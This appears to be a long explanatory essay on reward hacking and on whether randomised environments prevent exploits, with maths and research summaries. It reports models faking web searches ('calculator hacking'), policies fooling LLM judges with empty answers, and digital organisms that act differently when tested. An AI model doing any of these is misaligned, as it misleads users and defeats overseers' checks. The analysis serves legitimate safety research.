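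OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This setting accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that setting.

The instruction to be playful could explain some of that difference without any fault in the reward. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, introduced to encourage the Nerdy style, scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

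Under the Nerdy setting, this is a mild form of reward hacking. The designers wanted a certain style, and the reward gave too much weight to one part of it. Unlike the boat's stepping back and forth, which makes no progress, a goblin metaphor can be part of a playful response that still answers the question well. OpenAI doesn't report that the answers were otherwise worse.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy setting, the only one where OpenAI applied the reward. Over the course of training, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without that setting as with it. The increase without the setting seems to be a side effect of reward hacking under it, because the same network produces both kinds of answer, and a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. It doesn't meet the definition of reward hacking itself, since the Nerdy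 reward didn't apply to those prompts.

OpenAI also describes how later training can strengthen such a habit. Developers often collect a model's outputs and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If those outputs mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, even if the reward that started the habit has gone. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

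This evidence comes from OpenAI's own records, and the case for the spread depends on two rates that rose together. OpenAI doesn't describe a second training run without the reward, which would have been a more direct test. Still, the comparison of outputs for the same task makes the subject matter of the prompts an unlikely explanation.

Adding more kinds of prompt would probably not have prevented the habit. Tasks under the Nerdy setting already varied, and the word earned extra reward in about three quarters of the datasets. Prompts without the setting neither rewarded nor penalised the word, so training on them did not discourage it. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding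 tool.

### A browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1 also introduced a habit that was more misleading to users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI report that the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. For example, a model might enter a trivial sum into the tool and present its answer as the result of research. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and describe it as a new form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

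The behaviour is clearly deceptive, but it is harder to judge whether it is reward hacking. Williams and colleagues do not describe the reward that encouraged the habit or compare it with what a real search would have earned, so readers have to take OpenAI's classification on trust.

The habit is rare but persistent. In samples of real ChatGPT conversations, an automated grader found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Over the same period, the rate of a related habit, in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000.

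Williams and colleagues had tried to predict these rates by having GPT-5.4 write the next response in earlier conversations. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, which was 21 times too low. Most of the error appears to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. A test with a large and realistic variety of prompts can therefore still miss a habit if its tools work differently from the real ones.

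### Answers with nothing in them

The simplest habit is to give the same answer to every question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found it when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a model to answer reasoning questions, with a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge received each question with a reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The model being trained received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

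During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had stopped solving problems and produced only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept accepting them, although they contained no answer to compare with the reference.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such responses, including a colon and a single blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. None of the ten responses answers anything, so every acceptance is an error.

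| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Individual results differed a good deal from the averages. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted almost none of the empty responses to the general-knowledge questions, but it accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7 percent of the high-school competition problems in the MATH dataset.

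These figures explain why the training run collapsed. Let π₀ be the policy that answers "Solution" to everything, and let the context c be the question. The expected reward of this policy over all questions is simply the probability that the judge accepts the word:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[J(\pi_0; c)\right] = \Pr_{c \sim p(c)}\left(\text{the judge accepts "Solution" for } c\right)$$

With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, this probability ranged from 69.2 to 90.9 percent across the five sets and averaged 82.4 percent. If the judge grades real answers correctly, a model that tries to solve the problems earns a reward about equal to the share it gets right. It would have to solve more than 82 percent of them to do better than a model that writes one word. The probability was highest for AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, so the one-word answer earned the most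 reward on the problems that a model was least likely to solve.

This is reward hacking by any definition. The answer is also a fixed action sequence, but varying the questions does less to prevent it than varying a maze's layout does to prevent a memorised route, because the reward for writing "Solution" hardly depends on the question. Even a training set with thousands of different questions therefore leaves the weakness that the model exploits largely unchanged. New questions would help only if the judge rejected the empty answer often enough that honest attempts earned more reward.

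The same reasoning applies to the oscillating boat. With a different starting position or circuit shape, the agent could still gain points by looping wherever it found an arrow tile, unless the new layout also changed how the game awarded points. Çağatan and Zhao did not test this.

Because the fault lies in the judge, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on an expanded dataset. The original data had 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a label for whether the response was correct. For 20,000 of these questions, they had another model write a step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence, such as a statement that solving the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection. They labelled all these openings as wrong and added them to the original examples. They also made sure that none of the ten test responses was among the openings.

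The smaller of the new judges accepted only 0.1 percent of the empty responses on average, and at most 2.9 percent for any one response on any set. It agreed with human graders on ordinary answers about as often as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. The truncated openings account for only part of this result. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on the 160,000 original examples alone, accepted only 1.1 percent of the empty responses, with a highest rate of 11.5 percent. The extra examples mainly removed the remaining weak spots, which matter in training because a policy can exploit even one.

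Changing how the judge works had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts sometimes raised the average acceptance rate, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school arithmetic, from 12.8 percent to 87.6 percent. Showing the judge only the response and the reference answer worked much better in mathematics. On the same arithmetic problems, it reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 87.6 percent to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, it reduced the rate only from 62.3 percent to 50.1 percent, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge often needs to see such questions to assess the answer.

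Larger judges were not necessarily safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters accepted fairly few empty answers and judged real ones well, while those with 32 billion and 72 billion accepted more empty answers. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but it barely agreed with human graders on real answers.

The tests of the repaired judge used a fixed list of phrases, whereas a policy in training keeps searching for any phrase that the judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues showed that new ones are easy to find by looking for expressions close in meaning to those on their list. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "mental process", as the answer to 16.1 percent of the arithmetic problems.

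## When varying the environment removes an exploit, and when it cannot

Varying the environment removes an exploit when some other policy then earns more reward than the exploit does. Changing a maze's layout defeats a memorised route, but changing the questions does little to discourage a model that answers "Solution" to everything. In simple cases, it is possible to calculate how much variation is needed, and to show that for some exploits no amount is enough.

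### Comparing averages

Training on randomised environments aims at the average return over draws. If V_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π in draw θ, training has a reason to replace an exploit π_x with another policy π′ only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[V_\theta(\pi') - V_\theta(\pi_x)\right] > 0$$

The intended task doesn't appear in this condition because V measures the proxy reward. The condition concerns an average, so an exploit can fail completely in some draws and still do better overall than the alternative, as long as those draws are rare or the alternative takes a lot of effort.

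Even if a policy π′ meets the condition, training may not find it. For instance, the language models in the text version of Boat Race never produced a full lap that training could reinforce. But if no policy meets the condition, the exploit is the best policy, and better training only makes the agent more likely to learn it.

### Running right without looking

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal that is nearly always at the right-hand end of the level. A policy that always runs right fails in a fraction q of levels, so its average reward is 1 − q. A policy that first looks for the goal always reaches it, but looking reduces its reward by c in every level, so its average reward is 1 − c. Looking first earns more on average only if q is greater than c.

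Looking for the goal might reduce the reward only because it takes time. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving five steps later reduces a reward of 1 to about 0.95, so c is about 0.05. If the goal is somewhere else in 2 percent of levels, running right averages 0.98 and looking averages 0.95, so training favours the exploit. At 10 percent, running right averages only 0.90, so training favours looking.

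Designers also have to vary the feature the exploit depends on. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which neural networks evolved to learn which items were safe to eat. The researchers randomised which items were edible in each generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks. High-performing networks still ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do the opposite of whatever its last result suggested. Randomising the order solved the problem, because alternating between eating and refusing is right only half the time when each item is equally likely to be food or poison, regardless of what came before.

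Even when q is greater than c, training may keep the exploit, because it rarely finds exactly the best policy. If training can stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best, it can stop at running right whenever q is no greater than c + ε. With c = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the goal would have to be somewhere else in more than 8 percent of levels to rule this out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result for goal misgeneralisation. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that a wrong goal leads to worse behaviour than the right one in only a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best. If training is only guaranteed to find a policy within ε of the best, it can settle on this one whenever α is no greater than ε. The theorem shows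 only that this is possible, since it doesn't model which of several nearly optimal policies training will produce.

They also tested ordinary domain randomisation on a simulated mouse in procedurally generated mazes. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and the mouse learned to find its way around walls to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. This continued until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 percent of training levels. In a task with keys and chests, the two goals also had to differ in about 10 percent of levels, whereas 1 percent was enough in a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Langosco and colleagues had found 2 percent sufficient in CoinRun, a platform game.

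The share needed differed tenfold between similar mazes, so a percentage that works in one task is a poor guide to the percentage another needs. Training the mouse for much longer made it slightly more robust in the dish task, as expected if longer training reduces ε.

### A loop the agent can see

Now suppose that the proxy reward itself favours the exploit. In the earlier example, going round a loop for ever was worth 9.46 and finishing the task was worth 3.66. Imagine that 10 percent of levels contain such a loop and that the agent can recognise them. A policy that loops where it can and finishes everywhere else averages

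$$0.1 \times 9.46 + 0.9 \times 3.66 \approx 4.24$$

Always finishing gives only 3.66. If a share q of levels has a loop, looping where possible gives 5.80q more than always finishing. Making loops rarer reduces this advantage, but it stays positive as long as any levels have a loop.

This is true of any exploit the agent can recognise. A policy that observes the draw can behave differently in each one, so the best possible average is the average of the best possible returns:

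$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[V_\theta(\pi)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\max_{\pi} V_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

Adding thousands of levels without a loop does not change what the agent should do to maximise reward in the levels that have one.

If only one level in a thousand has a loop, the advantage is about 0.006, and the agent may never discover the loop. Designers can't rely on this, though, because longer training makes discovery more likely, even as it helps against the blind exploit.

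The exploit is also easy to miss in testing because the agent finishes 90 percent of levels normally. If the designers care only about finishing, the policy's true return is 0.9 × 3.66, or about 3.29, which is 10 percent less than if it always finished. This counts as reward hacking even under the definition from *Correlated Proxies*, if the base policy is one that finishes every level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes that definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

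### A loop the agent has to look for

Designers could instead make levels with and without the loop look the same. The agent then has to go round once, which takes 10 steps, to find out whether it gets a reward. If it does, it continues and collects the full 9.46. If it doesn't, it is back where it started with 10 steps wasted, and finishing is now worth only 0.99^10 × 3.66, or about 3.31. Checking first therefore averages

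$$9.46\,q + 3.31\,(1-q)$$

This is more than 3.66 when q is greater than about 0.35/6.15, or 5.7 percent.

| Policy | Loop in 2% of levels | Loop in 5% | Loop in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Loop where one is visible, otherwise finish | 3.78 | 3.95 | 4.24 |
| Check for a hidden loop, then loop or finish | 3.43 | 3.62 | 3.92 |

Hiding the loops therefore works only if they are rare enough. Otherwise, it lowers the agent's true return. With loops in 10 percent of levels, the agent that checks for them has a true return of 0.9 × 3.31, or about 2.98, compared with 3.29 when the loops were visible. The return falls because the agent now wastes time going in a circle before it finishes each ordinary level.

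The calculation assumes that the agent can remember whether the first lap earned reward. Without memory or an on-screen score, it can't tell after a lap whether it did. It can either leave at once in every level or keep circling in every level, and choosing between these at random does no better than the better of the two. Circling in every level averages 9.46q, which beats finishing only if more than about 39 percent of levels have the loop.

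Removing the agent's memory would therefore make the exploit much less attractive, but the agent needs that memory to perform well when the environment varies. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that the best policy in a randomised simulator generally depends on what has happened so far in the episode, and describes memory as critical to its guarantees about transfer to the real world. A walking robot that can't see how slippery the floor is, for example, has to judge from how its feet have moved. The same ability to learn from recent experience lets an agent discover that a loop earns reward.

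### Uncertainty about environments not yet seen

The agent can face this kind of uncertainty even if the designers hide nothing. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a limited set of training levels is consistent with many ideas about how new levels work. The agent can't tell which is correct until it acts in a new level.

They model this as an "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is one in which the agent doesn't observe the full state, and "epistemic" means that what it is missing is knowledge. At the start of each episode, the process draws an environment M from P(M | D), the probability of each possible environment given the training data D. M then stays fixed, but the agent isn't told which one it is in. If the initial probabilities were right, a policy's expected return at test time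 is exactly its return in this process:

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

The hidden loop is an example with only two possible environments. The main difference is that designers choose the probabilities in domain randomisation, whereas in the epistemic POMDP the probabilities depend on what the training data leave uncertain.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows, which works 95 percent of the time in every zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map and can't reveal when the windows would be better. In new zoos, the windows are better if the robot misreads more than 5 percent of the maps. This is the same condition as for the blind exploit, with a penalty of 0.05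 for looking.

Limited training can also produce a repeated behaviour that earns no reward. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to identify the item of clothing in a picture. It received a reward of -1 for every wrong guess and had to keep guessing until it was right. Once it had learned the training pictures, its first guess was always correct, so it had no incentive to learn what to do after a mistake. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated that guess at every step.

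Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure that a picture shows a shirt and 20 percent sure that it shows a coat, and each wrong guess carries a loss of 1. If it always says "shirt", it has a 20 percent chance of being wrong forever, which is a loss of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. Its expected loss is therefore 20. An agent that tries "coat" after "shirt" fails has an expected loss of only 0.2. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, in proportion to the square roots of the two probabilities. It would then say "shirt" two thirds of the time and make 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

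Ghosh and colleagues developed a method, LEEP, that tries to account for this uncertainty during training. It trains several policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. They tested it on four games from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, with 200 training levels for each. LEEP did better on new levels than a standard algorithm in three games and equally well in the fourth, although they acknowledge that it only crudely approximates the ideal.

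This helps with failures that come from memorising the training levels, but it does not protect against a reward loop. Trying another label after a wrong guess and doing a test lap are both sensible ways to act under uncertainty. If looping yields more reward than finishing, an agent that handles uncertainty better will be better at finding loops.

### Why randomisation does not make a flawed proxy safe

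Under Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable rewards, a careful choice of draws is unlikely to ensure that an increase in proxy reward never reduces the true reward. The theorem makes no assumptions about the transition function, and a randomised environment is mathematically one large environment whose state includes the draw. The theorem therefore applies for any distribution of draws, provided that the agent can observe which draw it is in.

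For agents with memory, Skalse and colleagues also give an argument that works even when the draw is hidden. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither treats all policies as equal, some policy must be the best on both. Otherwise, switching from the best policy for the true reward to the best policy for the proxy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. For the same reason, some policy must be the worst on both.

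If each reward is scaled from 0 for the worst policy to 100 for the best, a policy might score 30 on the proxy and 70 on the true reward. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the best and worst policies averages 50 on both scales. Switching from the first policy to this agent raises the proxy reward by 20 and lowers the true reward by 20, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. To avoid this contradiction, every policy must have the same score on both scales, so the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

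Randomisation changes each policy's average, but this argument works for any set of averages. Skalse and colleagues show that limiting the comparison to policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help either. They also proved that finite sets of policies are an exception. For any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the reward function does.

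*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for that result. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The corrected condition is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a straight line. If they did, expected return, which is a linear function of these counts, could only rise, fall or stay constant along the line, so any two useful rewards would rank the policies either identically or in opposite orders. Even with the correction, the result gives limited reassurance about neural networks, because they can change their action probabilities continuously and so don't choose from a short list of policies.

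Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", so the theorem doesn't make hacking inevitable. The theorem also doesn't count against randomisation for the agent that always runs right, because the reward for reaching the goal was correct and the varied levels only had to train the agent to look for the goal.

### Organisms that "played dead"

Randomisation can also remove one version of an exploit and leave another that is harder to detect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives an example from Ofria's research on digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and tried to stop their replication rates from improving while he did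 so.

Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, and they replicated quickly outside the test.

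Ofria changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped because organisms could no longer recognise the test, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then replicate faster.

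A simple calculation shows why random inputs were not enough. Let p be the probability that an organism performs a task on any one occasion, and suppose that the test eliminates it if it performs the task there. The chance that it survives the test and then performs the task on a given later occasion is

$$(1-p)\,p$$

If an organism performs the task with probability p, the chance that it doesn't perform the task in a single test but does perform it outside the test is (1 − p)p. This is zero for an organism that always or never performs the task, but 0.25 at p = 0.5. With four independent tests, the chance becomes (1 − p)^4 p, which is highest at p = 0.2, where it is about 0.08. More tests reduce the benefit of performing the task at random but don't eliminate it.

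Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This removed the need to infer an organism's behaviour from a single test. Although evolution differs from reinforcement learning, both favour whatever scores well on the test that designers actually apply.

### When randomness is the reward

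Variation can also create an exploit that would not otherwise exist. This happens when designers reward an agent for encountering things that are new or hard to predict, usually because the reward for the real task is too rare to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describe a common version of this "curiosity" reward. A second network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse. If x_t is the current observation, a_t the action and φ a network that reduces each observation to its main features, the reward is

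$$r_t = -\log p\left(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\right)$$

In an ordinary corridor, the predictions improve as the agent explores, so the reward fades and the agent has a reason to move on. But suppose a television switches to one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can only give each channel a probability of one eighth, so every press earns a reward of log 8, or about 2.08, however often the agent has pressed before. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this, known as the noisy-television problem, as a confusion between uncertainty that more experience would reduce and uncertainty that no amount of experience can.

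Burda and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned 1 for reaching it. The agent never found the goal in any trial without a curiosity reward, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Removing the curiosity reward would not have solved this problem, because the agent needed it to find the goal.

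The *Pokémon Red* agent that stayed among animated flowers and water had a similar problem, as Dharna and colleagues note, though its reward depended on novelty rather than prediction error. A small number of animations can produce a great many new screens. For example, ten independent elements with four frames each have more than a million combinations. Raising the novelty threshold worked because most of these combinations no longer counted as new.

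According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers have known about the noisy-TV problem since the early 1990s, and the first proposed solution was to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. The agent would then earn nothing for watching a television that stays equally unpredictable. A later approach ignored features of the environment that the agent can't affect, but this failed when the agent had a remote control for the television.

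Another method, random network distillation, makes the second network predict features of the current observation instead of the next one. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that an agent using this method would eventually stop watching a television that switches between a few fixed pictures, but could stay forever in front of one that keeps showing new pictures. The paper suggests using the prediction error as the potential in potential-based shaping, so that the agent would gain reward when it turned towards the television and lose it when it looked away.

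Burda and colleagues point out that a curiosity reward can fail in the same way without true randomness if the agent can't observe what determines the next state. Environment randomisation often creates this situation, for example by changing friction without showing the agent its new value. If friction stays fixed for an episode, a predictor with memory can infer its value, and the extra reward fades. But if the environment randomly replaces some of the agent's actions at every step, the outcomes remain unpredictable, and an agent trained with a curiosity reward could earn more by staying wherever those replacements have the most varied effects.

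## Random starts and sticky actions against memorised sequences

Randomness can trap a curious agent, but researchers have mostly added it to games to stop agents from memorising a series of button presses. Much of this work uses Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced software of the same name that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. At each step the agent receives an image of the screen and picks one of 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in score.

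The console had no source of randomness, and neither did the original software. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that each game always began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. If a skilled player scores 5,000 points, a program that copies the player's button presses also scores 5,000, without looking at the screen. The best fixed action sequence therefore scores as high as the best policy, so you can't tell them apart by score.

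### A search through past games

Machado and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores every game it has played in a tree. Each node of the tree is a history h, meaning all the actions and screens up to that point. After each game, the Brute works backwards from the last step and updates its estimate of what each action is worth:

$$\hat{q}(h,a) = r + \gamma \max_{b}\, \hat{q}(h',b)$$

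Here r is the reward for taking action a after history h, and h′ is the history that results. Actions the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity. Machado and colleagues set γ to 1, so the estimate is the highest score the Brute has achieved from that point on. In a deterministic game, repeating the same actions always earns the same score, so one try is enough to establish it.

In the next game, the Brute follows the best path it has found, with an occasional random action. Suppose its best game so far earned 200 points, and a random action at step 300 now leads to a game worth 260. The update makes that action the preferred one at step 300, and the Brute repeats the 260-point game until it finds something better. If the random action leads to a worse game, the Brute returns to the old path in the following game.

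The tree contains screens as well as actions, so the Brute technically takes observations into account. In a deterministic game, though, the actions determine the screens, so the Brute produces a fixed action sequence. It also learns nothing general about the game. Two histories that end in the same screen are still separate nodes, and what the Brute learns after one doesn't help it after the other.

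Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning agents, DQN and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, on five games. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen, while Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST estimates these values from hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured shapes. After 50 million frames of play, the Brute had the highest score in two games. In Asterix it scored 6,909, nearly twice DQN's score. In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

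### Random starts and random timing

One early defence was to begin each test episode with a random number of "no-ops", steps with no button press, before the agent takes control. This defeats a single memorised sequence, but everything after the start remains deterministic. If the number of no-ops ranges from 0 to 30, there are at most 31 versions of the game, and an agent could memorise a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well, and that the waiting has no effect in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road.

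Random starts add so little variation that *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) could test agents on every game that the random starts allowed. The paper checked agents trained with five well-known algorithms against 43 safety rules. All the agents broke 24 of the rules, including an easy one about not letting the gun overheat in the game Assault. Only four rules held for every agent. A good average over random starts can therefore hide failures that a complete check finds.

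Another method starts each episode from a position chosen at random from a set saved during human play. The agent then has to cope with very different situations, but again nothing is random after the start. The choice of positions can also distort the scores. In Pong, for example, a player can win 21 points in a full game, but not when starting late in the game.

Atari agents normally hold each action for a fixed number of frames, often four or five, because this makes learning simpler and faster. With random frame skips, the software instead draws the length of each action from a range, which changes the timing during play. If every action lasts two, three or four frames with equal probability, the starting time of the hundredth action typically varies by about eight frames either way, enough to make a precisely timed jump fail. However, the actions stay in the same order and each one still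 takes effect immediately. Machado and colleagues also object that the agent can't react to anything that happens while an action lasts.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions instead, with a probability of 0.25. At every frame, the software either carries out the action that the agent has just chosen, with probability 0.75, or repeats the last action it carried out. The chance that a new action arrives exactly k frames late is therefore

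$$0.25^k \times 0.75$$

The formula in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* swaps the two probabilities. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than a hundredth of a second at the console's 60 frames per second. If the agent holds each action for five frames, the software completely skips only about one action in a thousand.

These small delays add up over a long sequence. Suppose that a sequence has 100 actions, each different from the one before. It runs unaltered only if the software carries out every new action on time, which has a probability of

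$$0.75^{100} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about 3 in 10 trillion. Even a sequence of 10 such actions runs unaltered less than 6 percent of the time. A late action doesn't always matter, of course, so this calculation alone doesn't show how much of its score a memorised sequence would lose.

Machado and colleagues repeated their comparison with sticky actions. Each cell below gives the score without sticky actions, then the score with them. The last column gives the scores Bellemare and colleagues measured for an agent that presses random buttons in the deterministic games.

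| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN | Random buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 288 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 435 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 0.0 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 108 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 | 156 |

With sticky actions, the Brute does about as well as random button presses in all five games. DQN's score falls 11 percent in Asterix and changes by no more than 3 percent in the other four games. Machado and colleagues write that only the Brute's performance drops substantially, but this slightly understates the effect on Sarsa(λ), which loses almost a fifth of its score in two games.

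The Brute's collapse has two causes that this experiment doesn't separate. Its sequences no longer have the same effect each time, and it searches less well because every delay can produce a new screen and so a new, empty branch of the tree. An earlier experiment, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, tested agents after training. Networks that had evolved in the deterministic games did much worse once the researchers added mild randomness. Networks that had evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the added randomness.

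*Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for reinforcement learning, also compares DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered their scores, although they raised Rainbow's score in Space Invaders. Rainbow still outperformed DQN. The framework uses sticky actions by default.

The type of randomness also matters for agents that play properly. If the software sometimes replaced an action with a random one, a character near a ledge could step off it even when the agent had chosen the right action. With sticky actions, the agent can stop pressing the button a little before the edge.

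### Held buttons and steered loops

Sticky actions don't affect an agent that holds down one button. Its last action and its new one are the same, so it makes no difference which one the software carries out.

Bellemare and colleagues found that holding one button can score well. For each game, they tried every action by itself and recorded the score of the best one. In 9 of 55 games, this score beat the learning agents of the time and the other simple baselines. In Freeway, it was 21.0, compared with 19.1 for the best learning agent. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, the best action was to press nothing, which wins no points but loses none.

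Bellemare and colleagues also tested a noisy version of this baseline, which picks a random action 5 percent of the time. The table compares it with the steady version. The last column gives DQN's scores after 200 million frames with sticky actions, from later tests by Machado and colleagues.

| Game | One action throughout | The same with 5% random actions | Best learning agent in 2013 | DQN with sticky actions |
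|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 33.0 |
| Double Dunk | 0.0 | −20.3 | −13.1 | −8.7 |
| Journey Escape | 0.0 | −10,693.9 | −8,441.0 | −3,503.0 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −23.9 |

A few random actions are enough to ruin the strategy of doing nothing in Double Dunk and Journey Escape, probably because they draw the agent into a game it then plays badly. Sticky actions would leave that strategy's score at zero. An agent that pressed nothing would therefore still have beaten DQN in three of these games under the rules that Machado and colleagues introduced to discourage mindless play. In Freeway, by contrast, DQN learned to cross the road more often than an agent that holds one button, so the better policy could replace the trivial one without randomness.

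Random replacement does not work in every game either. In Freeway, the noisy version did slightly better than the steady one, presumably because the best action is to keep walking forward and an occasional sidestep or pause does little harm.

Reward loops can survive sticky actions for a different reason. An agent that watches the screen can see that it has turned late and correct its course. In the earlier example, the loop was worth 9.46 and the finish 3.66. Suppose each lap takes four changes of direction and the route to the finish takes 40. If each change comes a third of a step late on average and the only effect is lost time, looping is now worth about 8.3 and finishing about 3.2. Both are slower, but looping still earns about 2.6 times as much.

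Machado and colleagues acknowledge that agents in some games get the highest score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what people would consider the goal. They still use the score as their measure because most researchers do. Sticky actions therefore test whether an agent responds to the screen, so a boat that circles skilfully in a lagoon passes.

### Mazes learned by heart

An agent can respond to the screen and still rely on memory. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in small mazes where some objects gave positive rewards and others negative ones. The highest possible reward was 2.1 in every maze. The researchers trained separate agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones.

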